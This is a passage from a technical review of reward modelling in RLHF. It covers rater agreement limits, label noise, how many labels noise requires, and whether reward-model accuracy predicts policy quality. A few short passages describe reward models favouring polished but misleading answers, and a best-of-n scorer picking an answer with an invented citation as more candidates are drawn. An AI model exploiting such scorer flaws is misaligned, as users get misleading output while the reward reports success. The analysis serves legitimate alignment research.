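For an agreement rate of 72%, C lies between 72% and 83%. The low end applies if raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the other 56%, where no model can do better than chance. The high end applies if every pair splits 83 to 17. A team can't distinguish these two patterns from the agreement rate alone.

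The table below applies these bounds to agreement rates measured between raters of the same kind. The last column shows how often the majority choice of a panel of three or more raters matched another rater's choice.

| Source and pairs | Agreement rate | Range for C | Reward model's accuracy | Panel and another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit, 1.3B demonstration-only model | 68.6% | 69–80% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
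| Same, 6.7B demonstration-only model | 70.8% | 71–82% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| Same, 6.7B model also trained on comparisons | 60.4% | 60–73% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| Same, news articles, 6.7B demonstration-only model | 66.9% | 67–79% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | 72.6% | 73–84% | 72.4% | – |

In every row, the reward model's accuracy is within about two points of the agreement rate, so the models predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would. They could have learned everything possible from the labels only if C is at the bottom of its range. If C is near the top, they had roughly 10 points left to gain. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models were still improving, with accuracy rising by about 1.1 points for each doubling of the data and 1.8 points for each doubling of model size.

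The bound assumes that raters choose independently and that the reward model has no information about which rater made each choice. It allows for raters with different tastes, because p describes only a randomly chosen member of the pool. But a model given a rater's identity could learn her tastes and exceed C. Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn something about its raters even without being told who they are. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out raters and 72.4% on those who had supplied the training data.

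The agreement rate also has to come from the same kind of raters and pairs as the accuracy score. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement rate between researchers and crowd workers, so it doesn't directly limit how well a model can predict crowd workers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models by testing them only on comparisons in which the rater had expressed high confidence. Accuracy on those pairs could exceed a limit calculated from all pairs.

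### How a few extra labels narrow the range

Collecting several labels on some pairs can help a team tell whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. If every pair is equally noisy, the majority choice of three raters should be more predictable than one rater's choice, because two raters will often outvote a third's mistake. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the majority choice is no more predictable than a single rater's, because on an evenly split pair it is still equally likely to go either way.

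For a single pair, three raters' majority choice is the generally popular answer with probability (1 + (3d − d³)/2) / 2. Over all pairs, it matches a fourth rater's choice at the rate

M = (1 + (3E[d²] − E[d⁴]) / 2) / 2

With an agreement rate of 72%, E[d²] is 0.44. If every pair is equally noisy, the majority of three raters picks the popular answer 92% of the time, and M is 78%. If raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and the rest are coin flips, M is 72%, the same as for a single rater.

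Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs with enough labels, single raters matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time and the majority of three raters matched them 77% of the time. This is close to the prediction for equal noise. If the researchers are effectively drawn from the same pool as the raters, an M of 77% puts C between about 80% and 82%. The estimate is sensitive to M, and if M had been 75%, the range would have been 76% to 81%.

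The differences in difficulty described above don't contradict this result. Suppose raters agree 65% of the time on half the pairs and 80% of the time on the other half. The majority of three raters would then match another rater 78% of the time, barely less than if every pair were equally noisy. For M to fall well below that, raters would have to be nearly unanimous on many pairs and close to evenly split on many others.

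It is questionable to treat researchers as if they came from the same pool as raters. If they did, two researchers, two raters, or one of each would all agree at the same rate, apart from sampling error. On summaries from the small demonstration-only model, two raters agreed 68.6% of the time, two researchers about 73%, and a researcher and a rater 77.7%. Even if the groups were separate pools, people judging the same pairs independently could not produce these three rates, because the agreement within each group means a researcher and a rater could agree at most 71% of the time. The measurements may have covered different pairs, and the margins of error are several points wide, so small differences between these rates don't mean much.

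If instead the researchers were always right and each rater had an independent 28% chance of misjudging any given pair, the majority of three raters would match the researchers 81% of the time, and two raters would agree with each other only 60% of the time. In the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, so either they tend to misjudge the same pairs or the researchers make mistakes too.

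The panels in the table above avoid the problem because they compare raters only with other raters. If every pair were equally noisy, panels of three would match another rater on 74%, 77%, 65% and 72% of pairs in the four rows from Stiennon and colleagues. The measured rates were 74.4%, 73.1%, 66.0% and 74.5%. All but the second fit equal noise, although the margins of error for the last two are around seven points. Some panels had more than three members, which should raise the predictions. With a panel of five, the prediction for the first row would rise from 74% to 77%.

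A panel's score also gives a minimum for C, because a panel is one way of predicting a rater's choice and no method can do better than C. For the small model's summaries, C should therefore be at least about 74%, while the reward model scored 70.8%. Both figures have margins of about two points, so the gap could be smaller, but they suggest that this reward model had not reached its limit.

Conversations seem to produce more pairs in which neither answer is clearly better than summaries do. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each time with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference across the ten models. They then had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original rater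 on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average difference, 54.4% of pairs with an average near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

The last of these figures is weak evidence that some pairs are noisier than others. Even if every pair were equally noisy, some raters would choose the less popular answer, and sorting pairs in this way would collect those choices at the bottom. The figure for the pairs near zero is better evidence, because neither the reward models nor GPT-4 showed much preference for the answer the rater chose. In one such pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. There is little obvious reason to prefer either. In a pair at the other extreme, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one answer refuses while the other supplies it.

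Wang and colleagues also sorted the data by average score gap and trained new reward models on separate tenths of it. The models trained on the third and fourth tenths from the bottom predicted raters' choices about as well as a coin flip. This suggests that about a fifth of the comparisons taught the models almost nothing when used alone. It could also mean that reward models and GPT-4 fail to detect the same subtle differences that people notice. Repeated human labels would help distinguish between these explanations and show whether C for conversations really is closer to the bottom of its range.

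### Why a reward model can beat its raters

These limits all concern how well a model can predict one person's choice. A model that matches only 83% of individual raters' labels may still pick the better answer every time, if most raters prefer that answer. A later section covers pairs where most raters do not prefer the better answer.

A reward model can learn which answer most raters prefer even when each pair has only one label. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but they trained their reward model on many similar pairs labelled by different people. Other people's choices on similar pairs tend to offset one person's mistake.

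Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched the researchers' own choices 78.0% of the time, about as often as a single rater (77.7%) but less often than the majority of a panel (84.4%). Averaging over many raters' labels had not yet made the model as reliable as a panel vote. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than crowd workers did, even though it was trained on the crowd workers' choices.

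A reward model showed a clearer advantage over people on a set of comparisons that tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, while another research group had measured an average of 75% for people. This is only rough evidence that the model was more accurate than an average person, because the two scores come from separate studies and the test's designers decided which answers were correct. The model also made a few confident mistakes, preferring polished but misleading answers to honest admissions of ignorance.

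*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 crowd workers score 900 answers individually instead of comparing them in pairs, with about five workers scoring each answer. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, each worker's scores agreed with the average of the others' at 0.320, while scores from o3, an OpenAI model, agreed with the human average at 0.583. When the researchers looked at cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked time or knowledge of the subject. o3 is a general language model rather than a reward model trained on these workers' choices, but the result shows that a judge can agree with a group's average more closely than the group's own members do.

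A reward model's score can depend considerably on which labels it is tested against. On the news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched single raters 66.5% of the time and the majority choice of a panel 80.0% of the time. On summaries from the policy trained on comparisons, the figures were 62.3% and 75.0%. The panel figures have margins of six to ten points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the reward model was the same in both tests, so much of its apparent error against single labels probably came from the labels.

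## Does random noise stop the gains or only slow them?

Random errors slow preference learning, but they don't limit the quality a model could reach with unlimited data, as long as raters pick the better answer more than half the time on every kind of pair and training can average out their mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which is about rewards that a program checks, makes the same distinction between the rate of learning and its "fate", the level it finally reaches.

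### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose a careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. Suppose also that she sometimes slips and marks the opposite of what she meant. The chance of a slip is ε on every pair, and one slip has no bearing on another. She records a vote for A if she prefers A and doesn't slip, or if she prefers B and does:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

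Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's margin over an even split:

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Random slips shrink the margin, but the option careful raters prefer stays ahead as long as the slip rate ε is below 50%. If careful raters would choose A 80% of the time, a slip rate of 20% lowers A's share to 68% and a rate of 40% lowers it to 56%, so A still wins the vote in both cases.

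*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is enough for some improvement, even if its scores are the wrong size. The policy that best balances those scores against the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model will have a higher true reward than the starting model. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that rises with its score, which shifts probability from worse answers to better ones. The proof otherwise assumes only that some answers are better than others and that the starting model gives every answer some probability.

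Random label flips affect how large the improvement will be. When two answers are 3 points apart, flipping 20% of the labels lowers the better answer's share of choices from 95% to 77%, and a reward model fitted to those choices learns a gap of only 1.2 points. A 1-point gap shrinks to 0.57. If the team keeps the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the trained policy will move less than it would have with clean labels.

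### How many more labels noise requires

When n raters vote on a close pair, the result typically misses the true share by about 1/(2√n). Halving that error takes four times as many labels. If flips shrink the margin to (1 − 2ε) of its former size, the error has to shrink by the same proportion, so the number of labels grows by

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

| Noise rate | Share of the margin left | Labels needed, compared with no noise |
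|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

If every disagreement came from independent slips at a single rate ε, then (1 − 2ε)² would equal 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate from the previous section. For comparisons between two answers, 2A − 1 is kappa, so the multiple is 1/κ. An agreement rate of 72% would mean a noise rate of about 17% and 2.3 times as many labels as perfect raters would need. The 60.4% that Stiennon and colleagues measured after their model had learned from comparisons would mean 27% noise and 4.8 times as many labels. On these assumptions, well-run projects can afford the extra labels that noise requires, though they are expensive.

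Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for training a whole policy. Leaving out constants, the number of labels that is enough to bring a policy within Δ points of the best possible reward is

d / (Δ²(1 − 2ε)²)

where d is the number of parameters the policy has to learn. The derivation assumes a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, a starting model whose answers vary along all of those features, and developers who know ε and correct for it. Real language models satisfy these conditions only roughly. The result is also an upper bound, so the true cost of noise could be lower.

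Im and Li (2025) prove in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that, after a short training run, a model can still classify almost every new pair of answers correctly if the noise rate stays below a threshold. This threshold approaches 50% as the number of comparisons grows. When preferred and rejected answers look alike in the model's internal representation, the model needs more data to tolerate the same amount of noise.

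A noise rate of 20% cancels about one and a half doublings of the data, or 1.6 points of accuracy at the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured. A rate of 40% cancels more than four and a half doublings, or about 5 points. This conversion is rough because their labels were already noisy, but it suggests why a moderate amount of random noise can be hard to notice in a large dataset.

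### When more labels do not fix the problem

The rule assumes that every pair has the same chance of a flip. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance vary by pair, which is more realistic because some answers are harder to judge than others. The damage then depends on how the errors are spread across pairs as well as on their average rate. If raters slip on 20% of choices at random, a team needs 2.8 times as many labels. The average is also 20% if raters are always right on three quarters of pairs and wrong 80% of the time on the rest, but then extra labels only make the model more certain of the wrong answer on a quarter of the pairs. A later section covers these shared errors.

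Some noise that looks one-sided is harmless in this respect. For example, a rater may favour whichever answer appears first. Nishimori and colleagues show that uneven noise of this kind is equivalent to even noise at the average rate, because swapping two answers reverses the label. They also give the example of a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. That case is harder to treat as even noise, because whether the rater is wrong depends on which model wrote the better answer, and a reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style will learn to reward it.

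Even random flips can cause a lasting error if the training formula doesn't account for them. Suppose W is the best of four answers, X is 3.2 points below W, Y is 1.5 points below W, and Z is 1.5 points below Y. Z is therefore 3.0 points below W and slightly better than X. Raters compare only W with X, W with Y, and Y with Z, and 20% of their choices are flips. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model will put X 1.25 points below W. It will shrink each 1.5-point gap to 0.80, which puts Z 1.61 points below W and wrongly ranks it below X. The ranking is wrong because flips shrink one large gap proportionally more than two small ones, and even unlimited labels on the same three pairs would not correct it.

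A team can avoid this error by comparing every pair equally often, or by building the flip rate into the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did. Neither remedy is exact for language models, because nobody can compare all possible answers and the true flip rate is unknown.

A large network can also memorise wrong labels. If it is trained on the same comparison many times, it can learn to score the wrongly chosen answer higher without changing how it scores similar pairs. One rater's mistake and another's correct choice then no longer offset each other. The Llama 2 team trained its reward models on each comparison only once, because longer training could lead to this kind of overfitting.

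But noise can do harm before the model memorises anything. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With clean labels, the average score was 0.99. When they flipped 40% of the labels and used ordinary direct preference optimisation, the score was 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 1,000. Each step used 16 comparisons, so the low point came before the model had gone through its 10,000 training pairs once.

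A formula that corrected for the known flip rate kept the score at 0.99 with the same 10,000 pairs, although under the rule this noise rate multiplies the number of labels a task requires by 25. The task was probably easy, since the team had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, and so the team likely had far more clean data than it needed. With a large surplus, a team may see no loss from the noise.

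### Why close answers use up a budget

As a policy improves, more of its answers are similar in quality, and similar answers take more labels to tell apart. The table shows how many votes are needed to settle a single pair under the Bradley-Terry formula, where "settle" means that the 95% range for the vote share just excludes an even split. The middle column includes only the disagreement that the formula predicts, and the last two add random flips.

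| Gap in true reward | Chance that a careful rater picks the better answer | Labels with no flips | With 20% flips | With 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | About 1 | 9 | 110 |
| 1 | 73% | 14 | 46 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60 | 170 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 380 | 1,070 | 9,700 |

For small gaps, the number of labels needed is roughly 15 divided by the square of the gap, so it quadruples each time the gap halves. Flipped labels increase the number needed by a factor that also depends on the gap. For close pairs the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε)², while for lopsided pairs it is larger, but the number of labels needed is still small.

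A reward model needs fewer labels for each pair because it pools labels from similar pairs. But in Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, the number of labels needed also grows with the square of the precision required, so halving the gap to the best policy takes four times as much data.

Misranking two nearly equal answers does little harm on its own. If a team trusts a single rater, its expected loss on a pair is the gap between the answers multiplied by the chance that the rater picks the worse one. The loss is 0.09 points for a gap of 0.2, 0.27 for a gap of 1 and 0.14 for a gap of 3. It peaks at a gap of about 1.3 points, where raters still make frequent mistakes and the difference is large enough to matter. Collecting hundreds of labels for each near-tie would therefore usually be a waste.

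Many small improvements can add up to a large one, but each can be hard to detect. Ten successive changes to a policy, each worth 0.2 points, are together worth 2 points, and a careful rater would prefer the final answer to the original one 88% of the time. About three labels would settle that comparison, while settling all ten steps separately would take about 3,800 in total. A team that can't collect that many will accept some changes that make the model worse and reject some that would have made it better. Its progress will slow greatly even though its raters are as careful as ever and better answers still exist.

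Llama 2's comparisons show this pattern. The team measured reward-model accuracy separately for each strength of preference that raters could mark:

| Rater's mark | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons | Safety model on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
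| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

If the helpfulness model's errors came entirely from noise in the raters' choices, it would take about 6 labels to settle a typical pair in the top row and 430 in the fourth. Some of the errors must be the model's own, so 430 is probably too high. The team had also trained the model to separate its scores more widely on pairs with a strong preference, but this explains little of the fall in accuracy. Without that training, accuracy still fell from 79.1% to 54.5%.

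The share of pairs in the "negligibly better" category rose sharply over the 14 weekly batches, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. The team attributed this to better models producing answers that were harder to tell apart. Over the same period, the weekly batch grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000. Most of that growth came from hiring more raters and from raters getting faster, so it doesn't measure how many more labels are needed when answers are closer. The team was collecting labels at this scale when many of them had become nearly random, yet accuracy was still rising with more data at the end of the project.

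### Experiments with artificial noise

To measure how noise affects a finished policy, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, therefore trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the gold standard. Their policy, a 770-million-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the reward model, added errors at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained the policy on the resulting labels with direct preference optimisation.

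They tried three kinds of noise:

- random flips, equally likely on every pair;
- choices drawn from a Bradley-Terry formula, so that errors were more common on close pairs;
- choices based on the gold scores plus a random error, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations. The trained model won when its answer got a higher gold score than the starting model's answer to the same prompt. More noise lowered the win rate on both tasks. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%. It made the policy worse than its starting point only when the labels were completely random.

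This roughly matches the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, under which a noisy dataset is worth as much as a clean one with (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That fraction is 36% at a noise rate of 20%, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. If Gao and colleagues used all 93,000 training prompts in the summary dataset, they had about 370,000 pairs, and 45% noise would have left the equivalent of 3,700 clean ones, which could well be enough for a small improvement.

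At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. Most errors in the second kind fall on close pairs, so we would expect it to do less harm if those errors matter less than errors on clear pairs. The win rate may not show differences in how much quality the policy lost, because it counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally did not help. Discarding pairs with close scores worked for the second and third kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half the data, but it did not help with random flips, which were just as common among the remaining pairs. However, the filter used the gold model's scores, which a real team would have to estimate.

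The experiment's main weakness is its gold standard, which was a trained model. Any mistakes it had learned from its human raters counted as correct, both in the labels and in the final scores. A neural network's preferences may also be easier for another network to learn than human preferences are. The results are good evidence about random noise around a consistent standard, but they don't show what happens when the standard is wrong.

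Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset. These figures are somewhat less reassuring than the conclusion, because random guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean 55%, barely better than guessing, while keeping 95% would mean 66.5%.

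The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Shen and colleagues suspect that those labels were already noisier, and new flips add to the existing errors. If 25% of labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random raises the noise rate to 40%. The model then needs 25 times as many labels as with clean data, up from 4 times before the flips. Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% with more flips, so margins shrank as the formula for p′ describes.

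Im and Li chose a cleaner dataset, partly because of the noise in Anthropic's comparisons. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements written to reveal particular traits in a model, and flipped up to half of the labels. Accuracy stayed high at higher noise levels for a trait whose positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's internal representation than for one whose examples were close together. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the examples better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both measures. Stronger models may therefore be less sensitive to random flips, although they also produce answers that are harder for people to tell apart. The task was much simpler than judging long answers, and the flips were again artificial.

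### Experiments with human disagreement

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested whether a team should avoid the pairs on which people really disagree, which artificial flips don't show. They used Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, keeping only pairs that more than one rater had judged. Twenty-two raters split evenly on one such pair, and all 22 chose the same summary on another. Gooding and Mansoor trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering a range of agreement levels, and a random selection.

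The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on a random test set, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate. A second test compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
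|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Low-agreement pairs taught the model little, as expected if the majority choice on them is close to random. High-agreement pairs were not the best choice overall either. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that such pairs are often easy to judge from superficial features, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn subtler differences. However, that model was the most accurate on factual consistency, where the model trained on a range of agreement levels did poorly. The choice of pairs therefore seems to affect what a reward model learns as well as how fast it learns.

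Small summarising policies trained with these reward models again did best when the preference data covered a range of agreement levels and worst when agreement was low. This last test is weak because it scored summaries by word overlap with a reference. The random set had a similar spread of agreement to the set chosen for its range, so the difference between those two could be partly luck.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues found something similar with a simulated two-legged robot in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). After one round of feedback, training on the pairs with the highest agreement gave better results than training on those with the lowest. But it did worse than training on a random selection at standing and walking, and only slightly better at running.

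Their main experiment comes closer to showing what is left once random errors average out. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the robot learned from the majority choice. If each person had an independent 30% chance of error, a majority of fifty would be right about 99.9% of the time. For comparison, the researchers trained a second robot on labels from the task's hand-written reward, which also measured success. A score of 1 means doing as well as a robot trained directly on that reward.

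The two robots did about equally well until the last of the ten rounds of feedback. After that round, the robot trained on human choices averaged 0.61 at standing, 0.80 at walking and 0.53 at running, while the other averaged 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60. Yet people had come to agree with each other more during training, with kappa rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. Independent mistakes can't easily explain a gap that remains after fifty votes and appears when agreement is highest. People may have missed small differences between two good attempts, or shared an idea of good standing that differed from the hand-written reward. In either case, more votes on the same clips would not have closed the gap.

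## Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

A more accurate reward model usually gives a better policy, but accuracy only roughly predicts policy quality, and optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can undo the gain. Raters influence the policy only through the reward learned from their choices, so better labels help only if they improve that reward in ways that affect policy training.

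### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons not used in its training. This measure counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two reward models each rank 75 pairs out of 100 correctly. One misranks only near-ties, while the other misranks 25 pairs where one answer contains a serious error. The second is likely to train a much worse policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings are harmless to policy training or even help it, and proposes versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes they still predicted it only weakly.

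Held-out pairs also tend to contain answers from older or different models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on answers from a public dataset. It ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it would be used to train. Another reward model, trained on the policy's own answers, ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. The first model would score 13 points higher on a benchmark built from the public dataset, yet the team found that reward models of that kind worked poorly for training the policy.

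Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning uses their size. It raises an answer's probability according to how far its score lies above the average for that prompt. Suppose one reward model scores a policy's four answers 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, while another scores them 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. Both put the answers in the same order, but the second produces a policy gradient one twentieth as large.

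Multiplying every score by 20 would fix this example, and developers commonly rescale scores. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model spends most of its range on answers the policy hardly ever writes, such as separating gibberish from sense. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the answers the policy currently writes. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The problem doesn't arise in best-of-n selection, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, because only the order matters there.

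### Experiments that follow accuracy through to the policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of label quality in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels each time. They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons. They also measured how much gold reward a policy gained by optimising the copy's scores, as a fraction of what it gained by optimising the gold scores.

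More accurate copies generally gave better policies. The correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 when the policy wrote 1,280 answers and the copy picked one, and 0.64 when the team used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Squaring these figures suggests accuracy accounts for about 56% and 41% of the variation in policy quality. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments.

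The choice of test pairs affected how well accuracy predicted the result. For PPO, the most useful pairs combined a top answer with a middling one, which makes sense if training soon makes most of the policy's answers good. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two also helped a little. Testing on the policy's own answers did not consistently help, which seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' results. But Razin and colleagues varied where the training answers came from, while Wen and colleagues varied only how many labels were wrong, so a reward model of theirs that was worse on one source of answers was probably worse on the others too.

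Their experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and the dataset's answers. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. This sixth model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than the others. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward because it separated the policy's answers more widely. With longer training, the policies trained on imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes got worse.

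Accuracy was negatively correlated with improvement in this experiment, partly because the team included the squeezed model, and they say the relationship can differ with other reward models. The experiment does show that accuracy alone isn't enough. But among the five ordinary models, accuracy on the policy's own answers rose and fell with the variance, so we can't tell much about which of the two mattered more for those models.

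Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of training. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness. They suggest that the most accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

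This is probably not a real paradox. The reward models that judged the finished policies were only about 70% to 78% accurate, roughly as accurate as the best ones used in training. When a team compares many policies with a noisy judge, the top score will often go by chance to a policy that wasn't trained with the most accurate reward model. The results also come from one dataset and one family of small models.

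Two newer papers report results similar to Wen and colleagues'. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its harder benchmark predicted performance in best-of-n selection well, but that a high score was necessary, not sufficient, for good results in reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on one benchmark, HelpSteer3, correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also took their reasoning into account correlated more strongly. Most of the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken the correlation even if larger differences in accuracy had a large effect on policy quality.

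| Source | Use of the reward | Property of the reward model | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best of 1,280 answers | Accuracy | 0.75 |
| | PPO | Accuracy | 0.64 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, one pass | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| | | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | −0.51 |
| | | Variance | 0.83 |
| | | Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.94 |
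| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 0.37 |

*CleanRM* (2026) tests whether correcting for wrong labels affects the final policy. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, ordinary reward training gave a safety score of 0.665 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. Two existing correction methods raised it to 0.705 and 0.727, and the paper's own method scored higher still. Scores also rose on two other safety tests. This is good evidence that a cleaner reward signal can make the policy safer, although safety scores don't measure whether the answers stayed helpful.

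A team could judge each reward model by the policy it produces instead of by its accuracy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is expensive and noisy, and that the result depends on many choices made during policy training. This method also has the same weakness as the win rates described earlier, because human approval is both the training signal and the test.

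### Best-of-n with an imperfect scorer

The quality lost to an imperfect scorer is easy to calculate for best-of-n selection. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the true quality plus an independent error of the same size, a case of the model Wen and colleagues analyse. The scorer then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If raters also flip 20% of their labels at random, the scorer will match only 65% of those labels.

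When a scorer with 75% accuracy picks the highest-scoring answer, on average half of that answer's score is true quality and half is error in its favor. The true gain is about 71% of what a perfect scorer would achieve, however many answers it chooses from. A scorer with 65% accuracy would get 45% of the perfect gain, and one with 85% accuracy would get 89%. Choosing from more answers can make up for a weaker scorer. With 75% accuracy, picking from 100 answers gives a gain of 1.77, compared with 1.54 for a perfect scorer picking from ten.

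So far true quality always rises with n. Now suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive but invented citation. Such an answer is two points worse than average, but the scorer rates it above every ordinary answer.

| Answers to choose from | Perfect scorer | 75% scorer: average score of its choice | 75% scorer: true quality | True quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
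| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

With ten answers the flaw hardly matters, because the chance that any of them contains it is only 1%. With 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and the selected answer is worse on average than one picked at random. But few random pairs include a flawed answer, so the flaw lowers the scorer's accuracy by less than 0.2 points and would probably go undetected in a test set of a few hundred pairs.

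### Overoptimisation

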